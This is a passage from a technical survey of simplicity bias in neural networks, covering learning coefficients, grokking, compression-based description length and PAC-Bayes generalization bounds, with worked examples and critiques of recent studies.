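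Ji and colleagues ran into a more basic difficulty with Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. With a standard pull toward the trained weights, sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer reflected the trained solution. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions determined the samples almost entirely. They instead moved one component at a time and rejected settings that changed the predictions too much. They compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit that they had identified separately by intervening on the model. Changes in a component's total curvature during training tracked changes in its causal effect, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model.

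### Memorizing and generalizing solutions

Grokking offers a natural test because one training run passes through both a memorizing and a generalizing solution. Cullen and colleagues propose that the generalizing solution has the lower LLC, and derive exact formulas for a small network that adds two numbers modulo a prime p. The network has one hidden layer of K neurons, each of which squares its input.

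For the memorizing solution, they assume that the first layer keeps its random starting weights while the second layer fits the data. For the generalizing solution, in which both layers have learned, they assume that the solution is typical of what a network of that width can represent. Their main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024, which gives the following values.

| Solution | Formula for the LLC | Value |
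|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower limit | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorizing, upper limit | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalizing | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

These formulas give the generalizing solution the higher LLC, the opposite of what Cullen and colleagues propose. The comparison is uneven because the memorizing formula leaves out the first layer's 108,544 weights. The generalizing value would also be lower if many neurons were redundant, but it would still exceed the memorizing upper limit if the network used more than 343 distinct neurons. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimated LLC at the end of training grew in proportion to width, and take this as a sign that a wide network is not just a small solution with spare neurons. The formulas therefore don't show that generalizing lowers the LLC.

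Estimates made during training, averaged over 100 seeds, support their proposal. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on held-out examples climbed sharply and training accuracy barely changed. The trace of the Hessian followed a similar path until grokking was over, then began to rise while the LLC estimate kept falling until it levelled off. The two measures can diverge because a very steep direction adds at most about 1/2 to the LLC estimate but can add any amount to the trace.

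Local volume at a fixed tolerance depends on the constant c as well as the LLC, so a falling LLC does not necessarily conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that local volume falls during grokking on modular arithmetic. For example, the loss 10,000w⁴ has a lower LLC than w², but the interval of w where the loss is below 0.1 is only 0.11 long, compared with 0.63 for w². Its interval is the longer one only at tolerances below 0.0001. The relevant tolerance in the free energy is about 1/n, so the lower LLC becomes an advantage only with more than about 10,000 examples.

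It is also unclear whether a low LLC implies a particular mechanism. The known algorithm for modular addition gives each active neuron a wave of a single frequency. For the same kind of network, Levine lists as an open problem whether every exact solution with the lowest LLC in a region around such a solution must have this form. The smallest unsolved case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons.

### Changing the LLC of a bracket rule

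Wang and Murfet tested the link between the LLC and the choice of mechanism by changing the training data in the bracket task. If training favours solutions with a lower LLC, changing the data to raise one rule's LLC should make that rule less common. They used only training strings on which Equal-Count and Nested agree, so that the new data could not reveal which rule was correct.

To choose the strings, they estimated each string's susceptibility, which predicts how the LLC at a solution would change if that string had slightly more weight in the training data. They used the same kind of noisy samples as for the LLC estimate, and recorded the network's overall loss and its loss on the string at each sampled setting. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between the overall loss and the difference between the two losses (the string's loss minus the overall loss). A positive value means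 that extra weight on the string should raise the LLC.

They measured 1,024 training strings on 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, all with two or three layers and four attention heads per layer. They then averaged the susceptibilities over the three networks closest to Nested, which rejected about 91% of the test strings, and over the three closest to Equal-Count, which rejected 11.1%, 0.1% and none. Strings with a large gap between the two averages should affect the two rules differently. Two recognizable types stood out:

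- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `()))`. Their susceptibility was high for the Nested networks.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their depth is mostly below zero, as in `))()`. Their susceptibility was high for the Equal-Count networks.

Both rules answer false on both types. The most extreme strings on the second type's side had the answer true, but Wang and Murfet could not see a clear pattern in them, so they used the false strings, which were nearly as extreme.

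They built two new training sets from the original 200,000 strings. For the first, they removed 36,600 random false strings and added two copies of each of 18,300 new almost nested strings. For the second, they removed 67,100 false strings and added four copies of each of 19,000 almost equal strings. They then trained 100 networks on each new dataset, as they had on the original, and estimated how the new data changed the LLCs of 15 of the original networks. Accuracy in the table again runs from 0 for pure Equal-Count to 1 for pure Nested.

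| Training data | Intended change in LLC | Estimated change in LLC | Mean off-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, almost unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, much lower for Nested | 0.497 |

The first change worked as designed, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The second moved the networks towards Nested. Wang and Murfet had meant it to make Equal-Count more complex, but the LLC fell everywhere, with the largest drop for Nested. The difference between the two LLCs still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the error arose because susceptibilities describe very small changes to the data, while their changes were large. They attribute the second change's weaker effect to how common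 such strings already were. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are almost equal and only about 500 are almost nested.

In both cases, the rule whose LLC fell relative to the other became more common. This is good evidence that the measurements can identify data that affect which rule a network learns, but weaker evidence that the LLC causes the choice. The added strings also change the gradients that SGD follows from the first step, so they could favour one rule during training even if the volume around the finished solution plays no role. Wang and Murfet do not report a comparison with strings chosen by a simpler measure, such as the difference in loss between the two kinds of network.

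They also do not say whether Equal-Count, the more common solution on the original data, had the lower LLC on that data, although they plot the original estimates for the 15 networks. Their result therefore concerns how a shift in the LLCs changes the proportions, and leaves open whether the LLCs could have predicted the original proportions.

Wang and Murfet also changed how induction heads, a known circuit, developed in a language model with three million parameters. Removing the weight from tokens that their measurements linked to these heads almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, and adding weight to those tokens made them form earlier. The measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

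A follow-up paper, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), applied the method to a reward model with nine billion parameters, which scores responses according to human preferences. Reweighting the training data raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on comparisons where the worse response was longer or more heavily formatted, but lowered it by 14.0 points where the better response had those features. Using susceptibilities, the experiment targeted losses on a benchmark instead of LLCs. It therefore shows that the method can work on a larger model, but doesn't test whether training prefers a lower LLC.

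### From the posterior to SGD

The free energy formula implies that Bayesian learning favors a low LLC, but no theorem extends this result to SGD in general. The formula also describes learning as the number of examples grows, whereas grokking happens on a fixed dataset as training continues. Cullen and colleagues distinguish these two processes and leave open how they are connected. Wang and Murfet count their retraining results as further evidence that SGD follows the posterior.

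The original bracket results are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the formula. At equal loss, the posterior odds are roughly n raised to the difference in LLC. With 200,000 training strings, a difference of just 1 gives odds of 200,000 to 1, and odds of two to one require a difference of about 0.06. Yet networks of the same design, trained on the same data, regularly end up near either rule. The two LLCs could be almost identical, or small differences in loss and the terms that the formula leaves out could offset the difference between them. It seems more likely that SGD settles into one region before it can sample both in proportion to their posterior probability, as it did in Ning Yang and colleagues' experiments. If so, the LLC could still influence the outcome, but much less than the formula predicts.

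Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks, where both the Bayesian theory and the path of gradient descent are easier to calculate. When such a network starts from small weights, its loss can fall in a series of steps. The network learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then its loss plateaus until it learns the next. Levine asks whether a quantity like the LLC rises at each step as the loss falls. The LLC is defined only at a minimum, but each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions, so even stating the question precisely requires new mathematics.

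## Compressibility and description length

The LLC measures how many extra bits are needed to locate a solution each time the loss tolerance halves. Researchers can also count bits more directly, by compressing a network until it stops working. A network that still works after heavy compression is simple in one sense, but the literature uses "simple" in at least four senses, which can conflict.

### Four meanings of "simple"

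| Meaning | Quantity | Usual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Short program | Length of the shortest program that computes the function, known as its Kolmogorov complexity | Compress the function's code or its list of outputs |
| Few bits for the weights | Bits needed to store the parameters precisely enough | Round or delete weights until the loss rises |
| Few bits for the data, given the model | Bits needed to correct the model's predictions | Add up −log₂ p over the correct labels |
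| Smooth function | How much the output moves as the input changes | Follow the output along lines between inputs |

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A compressor gives only an upper bound, because a shorter program might exist that the compressor cannot find.

A tall square wave has a short program but is not smooth. Let f(x) be 1,000 when the whole-number part of x is even and 0 when it is odd. One line of code computes this function, yet its output jumps by 1,000 at every whole number. A gentle curve through 1,000 random heights is smooth but needs a long program, because the program has to store the heights, which takes 10,000 bits at ten bits each.

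Having a short program that generates a network's weights doesn't guarantee that a given method will compress them well. For example, someone could fill a network with a million weights from a random-number generator with a known seed. The generator and seed form a short program for the whole network, but a method that rounds the weights one at a time would not be able to use that structure to compress them.

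Two classifiers with the same training loss need the same number of bits to encode the data, so any difference in their total description length must come from the bits needed to describe the model.

### A two-part code for the bracket task

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) explains description length with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels. In a two-part code, Alice first sends a model, then the labels, encoded using the model's predictions. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

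Suppose the inputs are bracket strings, half of them labeled true. Alice could send a lookup table with one bit per label. She could also send a program for Equal-Count, which might take 300 bits, or for Nested, which might take 400 because it must also check that the depth never falls below zero. Or she could send a rougher rule that takes 100 bits and is right 99% of the time. If the code assigns probability 0.99 to each of the rule's answers, correcting the mistakes takes about 0.081 bits per label. The program lengths are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

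| Model | Total for 100 strings | Total for 1,000 strings | Total for 200,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Rough rule | 108 | 181 | 16,259 |
| Equal-Count | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Nested | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The lookup table gives the shortest total description length for 100 strings, the rough rule for 1,000, and Equal-Count for 200,000. Equal-Count's total becomes shorter than the rough rule's at about 2,500 strings. Nested's total is 100 bits longer than Equal-Count's at every size, because neither rule makes mistakes on these strings.

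Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that neural networks change which features they use when additional training data changes which model gives the shortest total description length. The part of this total that depends on the model is L + N·D, where L is the model's length, N is the number of examples and D is the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's. A longer but more accurate model gives a shorter total once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D.

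Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape is the reliable clue. Its colour is an easier clue, but the link between colour and label varies between the sources of the data. A watermark at the edge of the image reveals the source, but using it requires memorizing many random patterns. The theory predicts that more data will move networks from colour to shape in some conditions and from shape to the watermark in others, so extra data can make a network either more or less robust. They report that trained networks went through the same sequence of solutions as the best two-part code.

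The amount of data matters for those clues because they differ in how well they predict the training labels. When two rules fit equally well, as Equal-Count and Nested do, the theory predicts that models will learn the shorter one at every dataset size. This does not match the split that Li and colleagues observed.

### Codes for real networks

Storing every weight at full precision makes a very inefficient code. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so Alice can send all the labels without a model in about 166,000 bits. Sending a network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits.

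Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. With 16 possible values, a weight takes four bits. Pruning sets some weights to zero, so only the others need to be stored. A researcher increases either kind of compression until the loss rises by a chosen amount, and treats the remaining size as an estimate of the solution's complexity. Even so, the compressed networks that Blier and Ollivier collected from earlier work took more bits to store than the labels those networks predicted.

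A variational code saves space by encoding the weights only as precisely as the task requires. The length of the weights' description is the KL divergence from a prior over the weights to a narrower distribution fitted to the data. When Blier and Ollivier used this method on MNIST images with random labels, the fitted weights carried no information, and the total code was no shorter than one without a model. With the true labels, the code was much shorter, and about half of it described the weights.

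A prequential code avoids sending the weights at all:

1. Alice sends the first few labels without a model.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same network on the labels sent so far, using the same procedure and random seed.
3. Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels.
4. They add that batch to the training set and repeat until Bob has every label.

The total code length includes the mistakes the network makes while it learns. Suppose the network predicts four two-class labels in turn and gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Encoding the labels takes 1, 0.74, 0.32 and 0.15 bits, for a total of 2.21 bits, compared with 4 bits for guessing. If the finished network gives all four correct labels a probability of 0.9, encoding them with that network takes 0.61 bits. The other 1.60 bits are an estimate of the description length of what the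 network learned.

| Code | MNIST labels (thousands of bits) | CIFAR-10 labels (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Pruned and quantized network | more than 400 | more than 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The prequential code was by far the shortest. Its networks were also the most accurate among those whose code was shorter than the uncompressed labels. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the length of a prequential code as the area under a learning curve, so a network that learns from fewer examples has a shorter code. A complete description must also include the learning algorithm, since the receiver has to run it.

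The prequential code measures a training procedure on a dataset, not one set of weights, so it can't distinguish an Equal-Count network from a Nested one if both learned from the original bracket strings. A researcher could instead label a wider set of strings by each rule separately and compare how many bits the same architecture needs to learn each rule.

### Random networks and short programs

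In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly untrained networks favour simple functions. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one bit. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each possible input, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ functions. They estimated a function's complexity K with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which gives low scores to strings made of repeated pieces. They then gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time.

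When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2^−K. The number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. For example, functions with K = 100 outnumber those with K = 20 by a factor of about 2⁸⁰, but each is less probable by the same factor.

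Mingard and colleagues could weaken this bias because their networks used tanh, an activation function that flattens out for large inputs. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random networks almost always computed one of them.

They then trained both kinds of network on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The network with the stronger bias generalized much better when the target was simple, and usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the other network usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

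Peleg and Hein found that large initial weights can also make SGD itself generalize worse. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks well for both weight scales without using SGD, by multiplying the measured prior by the probability of fitting the training data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights again led to worse generalization, and on MNIST, random networks with larger weights were more complex by a different measure.

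These results concern functions, regardless of the mechanism that computes them. Two circuits that return the same answer on every input, as Clock and Pizza do, have the same Kolmogorov complexity. But Equal-Count and Nested are different functions, so a prior of this kind could favour one over the other. Mingard and colleagues propose that their result explains why large networks generalize at all, and accept that SGD can add useful biases.

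### When a bias towards smooth functions hurts

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual preference for simple functions suits every task. They measured complexity by total variation, which is the total amount the output rises and falls as the input moves in a straight line from one training input to another. Outputs of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 have a total variation of 1, while outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 have a total variation of 3. Total variation measures smoothness, so the square wave would score very high.

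To change the bias, ReLU was replaced with an activation function learned for each task and described by its height at about 50 points. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the heights to improve performance on held-out examples. Each round began with new random weights and a new data split, so that the function would work in later training runs.

- On four image classification datasets, the learned functions gave little or no improvement. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU already in wide use.
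- When the networks had to predict an image's class number as a quantity, the learned functions improved accuracy clearly and produced less smooth networks.
- On 16 datasets of tables, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which can change their answer abruptly at a threshold. Learned functions closed the gap.
- On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned, wave-like function reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner, and the long delay of grokking almost disappeared.

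Modular addition has a very short program (add the numbers and take the remainder), but its answers form a repeating pattern with sharp jumps. ReLU networks have difficulty with it, which suggests that their bias depends more on smoothness than on program length, at least on this task.

Teney and colleagues also trained networks on images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and were at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. Networks with an activation function learned for the photographs relied more on the photographs, but with enough training they still came to rely mainly on the digits. The search for this activation function used validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the researchers had to decide in advance which clue they wanted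 the networks to use.

Moving the weights of trained networks in random directions showed that, for one of the tabular datasets, weight settings near the most accurate network computed much less smooth functions than those near the ReLU network. This suggests that the bias depends on which functions the architecture makes common in parameter space, in line with the volume hypothesis.

### Compressibility and the LLC

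Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect compression to the LLC in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is a two-part code whose length exceeds the unavoidable minimum by λ·log n plus smaller terms. The code achieves this length by giving shorter names to solutions that fill more of parameter space.

They also give a less formal argument about quantization. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h divides parameter space into cells of volume h^d. A cell has to fit inside the low-loss region, whose volume is roughly ε^λ, where ε is the loss tolerance and λ is the LLC. Setting the two volumes equal gives about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, so a network with a higher LLC should need more bits.

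Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each checkpoint, they cut off extreme weights, rounded the rest to evenly spaced values, and chose the cut-off that kept the loss lowest. They then found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Within each model, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC over a large range of checkpoints. The fit, which excluded checkpoints outside that range, had an R² of at least 0.98.

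The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks. The LLC and the number of values both generally rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. The theory also predicts that the number of bits is linear in the LLC, but Urdshals and colleagues plotted the number of values, whose logarithm is the number of bits. The predicted and measured sizes also differ greatly. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds, and an LLC of 500 in a model with a billion weights would imply half a millionth of a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5. The formula leaves out constants and applies only to small tolerances, and Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their LLC estimates may be far from the true values.

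Other kinds of compression gave mixed support. Copies with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less noise proportional to each weight, and less factorization of their weight matrices into smaller ones. Noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated pattern, and the results of removing attention heads were too irregular to compare. All these comparisons follow a single model as its loss changes, so they do not show whether the solution with the higher LLC is less compressible when two solutions have equal loss.

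### Predicting when transformers memorize

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses program length to predict when small transformers memorize and when they generalize. In one of its three tasks, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. Each training sequence comes from one of D urns, with D between 4 and 4,096. The other two tasks are fitting lines and classifying items.

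They compared each transformer with two ideal predictors that use the same strategies as in Gibson and colleagues' experiments. The memorizing predictor stores all D urns and averages their predictions, giving more weight to urns more likely to have produced the sequence. The generalizing predictor counts each type of ball in the sequence and adds one to every count.

To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program, removed the comments, and bundled it with any data it needed. They ran four standard compressors on the bundle and used the smallest compressed size as the score. The memorizing predictor's score grows with D because its bundle contains the table of urns, while the generalizing predictor needs no table.

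They then wrote the log odds in favour of memorizing after N training steps as

γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − log 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and K_M and K_G are the two complexity scores. The formula has three adjustable numbers. γ sets the weight of the loss, α makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps, and β changes how steeply the penalty rises with complexity. Early in training, the second term dominates and favours generalizing. The first term favours memorizing and grows with N, so it can eventually outweigh the second. If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity term makes the switch take four times as many steps.

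They fitted the three numbers to 80% of the combinations of D and N in each condition and kept the rest for testing. The formula predicted the transformers' outputs with a mean R² of 0.97 for line fitting, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns, and 92% agreement for classification. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorizing takes over grows faster than D, although the last two switches did not match the predicted times.

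The role of program length is less certain than the fit suggests. Without β, the complexity penalty was far too strong, so a literal prior of 2^−K does not describe these transformers. Wider networks also had a smaller β and memorized more, so the penalty depends on the architecture. In three classification conditions, the two programs had nearly the same compressed size, but transformers trained on few items clearly memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalizing program's size by five to correct for this. Copying an item from earlier in a sequence takes little Python code, but it may be much harder for a transformer to learn. The size of the memorizing program also grows with D, so another quantity that grows with D might fit equally well. Removing any one of the three adjustable numbers made the fit worse, but this doesn't rule out a different measure of complexity.

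The formula uses only the transformers' outputs, so a good fit does not show that their internals contain anything like the two programs. Gibson and colleagues' replacement test gave evidence about internals for a related task.

### What compressed weights reveal about a mechanism

Compression can rule out pure memorization. A file of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B networks, so a file much smaller than 200,000 bits can encode very few of the possible lists of 200,000 true-or-false labels. Li and colleagues' smallest bracket transformer had 53,000 parameters. If it still classified every training string correctly with three bits per weight, its 159,000 bits would be too few to store the 200,000 labels separately, so it would have to use some pattern in the strings.

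The file size would not identify the pattern, because the programs for Equal-Count and Nested might differ by 100 bits, which is negligible next to 159,000. A larger file would not prove that the network memorized its data either, because a better compressor might shrink it.

The result also depends on how the weights represent the function. In the network that outputs u·v·x, setting (u, v) to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives the same function and the same LLC. The values −1, 0 and 1 can store the first setting exactly. The second needs 201 values, from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1, if both weights share an evenly spaced grid. Giving each layer its own grid removes this difference, but other changes to the weights that preserve the function can still affect rounding.

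A tolerance based on average loss can also hide mechanisms that rarely matter. A circuit that lowers a language model's loss by 5 on one token in 100,000 changes the average by 0.00005. Compression that allows the loss to rise by 0.5 could destroy this circuit with almost no effect on the measured loss. Measuring how many bits a particular mechanism needs requires testing the compressed network on inputs that depend on it. In the bracket task, a researcher would compress Equal-Count and Nested networks with matching training loss and record how far each can be compressed before it stops following its rule on strings where the two rules give different answers.

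## PAC-Bayes bounds

The size of a compressed network can also help bound its error on new data. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") is a theorem that guarantees, with high probability, that error on new examples from the same source as the training data is below training error plus a complexity term. If two networks fit the training data equally well, the simpler one gets the stronger guarantee, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will generalize better.

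### A standard bound

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a version due to David McAllester. For any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong answers, it is

new error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

- n is the number of training examples, drawn independently from one source.
- P, the prior, is a probability distribution over networks that the researcher fixes before seeing the examples.
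- Q, the posterior, is any distribution over networks, and it may depend on the examples. It need not be the Bayesian posterior. Both errors in the formula are averages over networks drawn from Q.
- KL(Q‖P) is the divergence of Q from P, in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.
- δ is the largest allowed probability that the training examples are so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. With 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

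The proof is easiest to follow for single networks. If someone picks a network before seeing the data, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). With 50,000 examples and t = 0.01, that is about 1 in 22,000. But training searches through many networks, and among a million of them, about 45 could look that much better than they are. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, handle this by dividing up the permitted probability of failure:

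1. Give each network h a share δ·P(h) of the total.
2. Set exp(−2nt²) equal to that share and solve for t, which gives t = √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].
3. Add up the shares. Their sum is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every network's true error is within its own margin t.

A network with a high prior probability therefore gets a small margin. If Q is spread over many good networks, KL(Q‖P) replaces ln(1/P(h)). For example, a single network with a prior probability of one in a million has a complexity of 13.8 nats, but spreading Q evenly over 1,000 such networks reduces this to 6.9 nats, because it doesn't matter which of them is drawn. The full proof for distributions also replaces ln(1/δ) with the slightly larger ln(2√n/δ).

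### Why the prior must come first

If a researcher could choose the prior after training, they could give the trained network a probability of 1, which would make the KL term zero. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound would then seem to prove that a lookup table that had memorized every training label has an error rate below 1% on new data. The proof fails because the shares in step 1 have to be set before anyone knows which networks will fit the training data well.

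A researcher may fit the prior to one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. This often gives a much lower bound, but Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, argue that such a bound explains little. They tested the network at the centre of such a prior on the remaining data and got a guarantee as good as, or better than, earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with priors of this kind. Most of the learning had happened while the prior was being fitted, and the complexity term does not measure that step.

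### Flatness or file size as the complexity term

A flat solution can have a low KL term because Q can spread over a wide region without raising the training error. If Q is the prior restricted to a region, the KL term is minus the logarithm of the region's prior probability, so it shrinks as that probability grows. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described the same reduction, measured in bits.

Local volume can therefore supply the complexity term directly, but the term can be too large to give a useful bound. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 829 million nats, so the margin would exceed 100% unless there were more than 414 million independent examples. Researchers call such a bound "vacuous" because it guarantees no better performance than guessing.

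When a network is compressed to a file, the prior can favour shorter files. Lotfi and colleagues show that, under such a prior, a file of l bits has a complexity of at most l·ln 2 + 2·ln l nats. A complexity of 1,000 nats corresponds to a file of about 1,420 bits, or 178 bytes.

### Why a lower bound does not mean a lower error

Suppose two networks classify all 50,000 training examples correctly and have complexity terms of 1,000 and 4,000 nats. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(2√n/δ) is 9.1.

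| Complexity (nats) | Calculation | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | √(1,009.1 / 100,000) | 10.0% |
| 4,000 | √(4,009.1 / 100,000) | 20.0% |

Because of the square root, four times the complexity only doubles the margin. The true errors could still be 8% for the first network and 1% for the second, since both are below their limits. The second network might have a high complexity term only because nobody found a good way to compress it, or because the prior happened to give it a low probability. Showing that the first network is better would require a lower limit on the second network's error that is above the first network's upper limit. Testing both networks on held-out examples is simpler. With 10,000 examples, each measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, with 95% confidence.

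Bazinet and colleagues' results show that the bound for a single network can vary widely. They bound the error of a simpler surrogate network, then add a bound on how often it disagrees with the target network, measured on unlabelled examples. Their target was a ResNet18 with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10. Depending on how they trained the surrogate and bounded its error, the bound on the target's error was 17.4%, 28.1%, 35.1%, 57.1% or 81.7%.

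The bound also does not measure which solution training prefers. As Zhu and colleagues point out, it depends on a network's prior probability and its performance on the training data, not on the procedure that found it. A researcher can fix a prior that gives Equal-Count and Nested a probability of one half each, and the two rules then have identical bounds even if gradient descent prefers one of them.

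### From two-class digits to ImageNet

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network in 2017. They started from a minimum found by SGD and adjusted a distribution around it to cover a large volume of low-loss solutions. For networks drawn at random from that distribution, they bounded the error at 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues based their bound on the network's compressed size, and bounded the error at 46% on the ten-class version and 96.5% on ImageNet.

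Lotfi and colleagues greatly improved on this by limiting what training could change. They started from random weights θ₀ and trained only a short list of numbers w, setting the full weights to θ₀ + Aw, where A is a fixed random matrix. They then rounded w to a few learned values and compressed the result. The fixed decoder includes the seed that generates θ₀ and A, so only w adds to the file size.

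| Dataset | Error from guessing | Bound, prior fixed without data | Bound, prior fitted to part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image, the networks became less compressible and the bound became looser. Starting from a network trained on other images made the bound tighter. The complexity term can therefore reflect structure that a network shares with its data, even when the bound is well above the true error.

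More recent certificates for image classifiers use other measures of complexity. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) bases its certificate on the quality of a network's internal representation and reports bounds of 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100 for unmodified networks trained from scratch.

### Bounds for language models

Recent bounds for language models cover three different things: predicting the next token, solving problems with checkable answers, and classifying text.

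Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the loss on the original training task, next-token prediction. Tokens in a document aren't independent, so earlier work treated each document as one example and had to compress models more than a hundredfold, which severely hurt their performance. Finzi and colleagues instead hold each training context fixed and ask how the loss would change if the next token were drawn again. They also use the fact that a good model's loss varies little from token to token, so the largest term in the margin grows in proportion to complexity per token rather than to its square root.

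In the paper's typical example, the model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and uses three bits per parameter. The bound is about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss of about 2, whereas guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11. For Pythia models trained at a similar ratio of parameters to tokens, the bound improved with model size. It applies to a rounded and slightly smoothed copy of the model, and to newly sampled next tokens in contexts from the training data, so it doesn't directly limit the loss on new documents.

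*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the internal features a model uses. It bounds the loss at 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B. Random guessing would give 15.62 and 17.97, and the measured losses were only 7.37 and 6.43.

Zhu and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy on new problems for a four-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They first trained a large "teacher" update to the model, then trained a "student" update to imitate it with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student update could be stored in 3,426 to 7,987 bits, depending on the subject. For mathematics, 7,726 bits and 456,285 problems give a gap of about 7.7 percentage points between measured and guaranteed accuracy, before smaller corrections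 for random sampling. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

The newest results are for "guardrail" models, which judge whether a response is safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned five of these models, with up to eight billion parameters each. They compared LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, with a much more restricted update. The smallest version of this update for one eight-billion-parameter model took 80 bits.

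On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled exchanges, the restricted updates had error bounds between 16.9% and 22.6%. LoRA updates took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and their bounds were 100%. Yet the restricted models had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher, so choosing the model with the lower bound would have given the worse model.

Both fine-tuning results depend on treating the original model as part of the prior. This is legitimate as long as that model was fixed without using the examples in the bound, but the complexity term then measures only the update. It excludes everything the original model had already learned, including any mechanism that the update merely switches on. Ten bytes is therefore the size of the update, which doesn't show whether the finished model works in a simple way.

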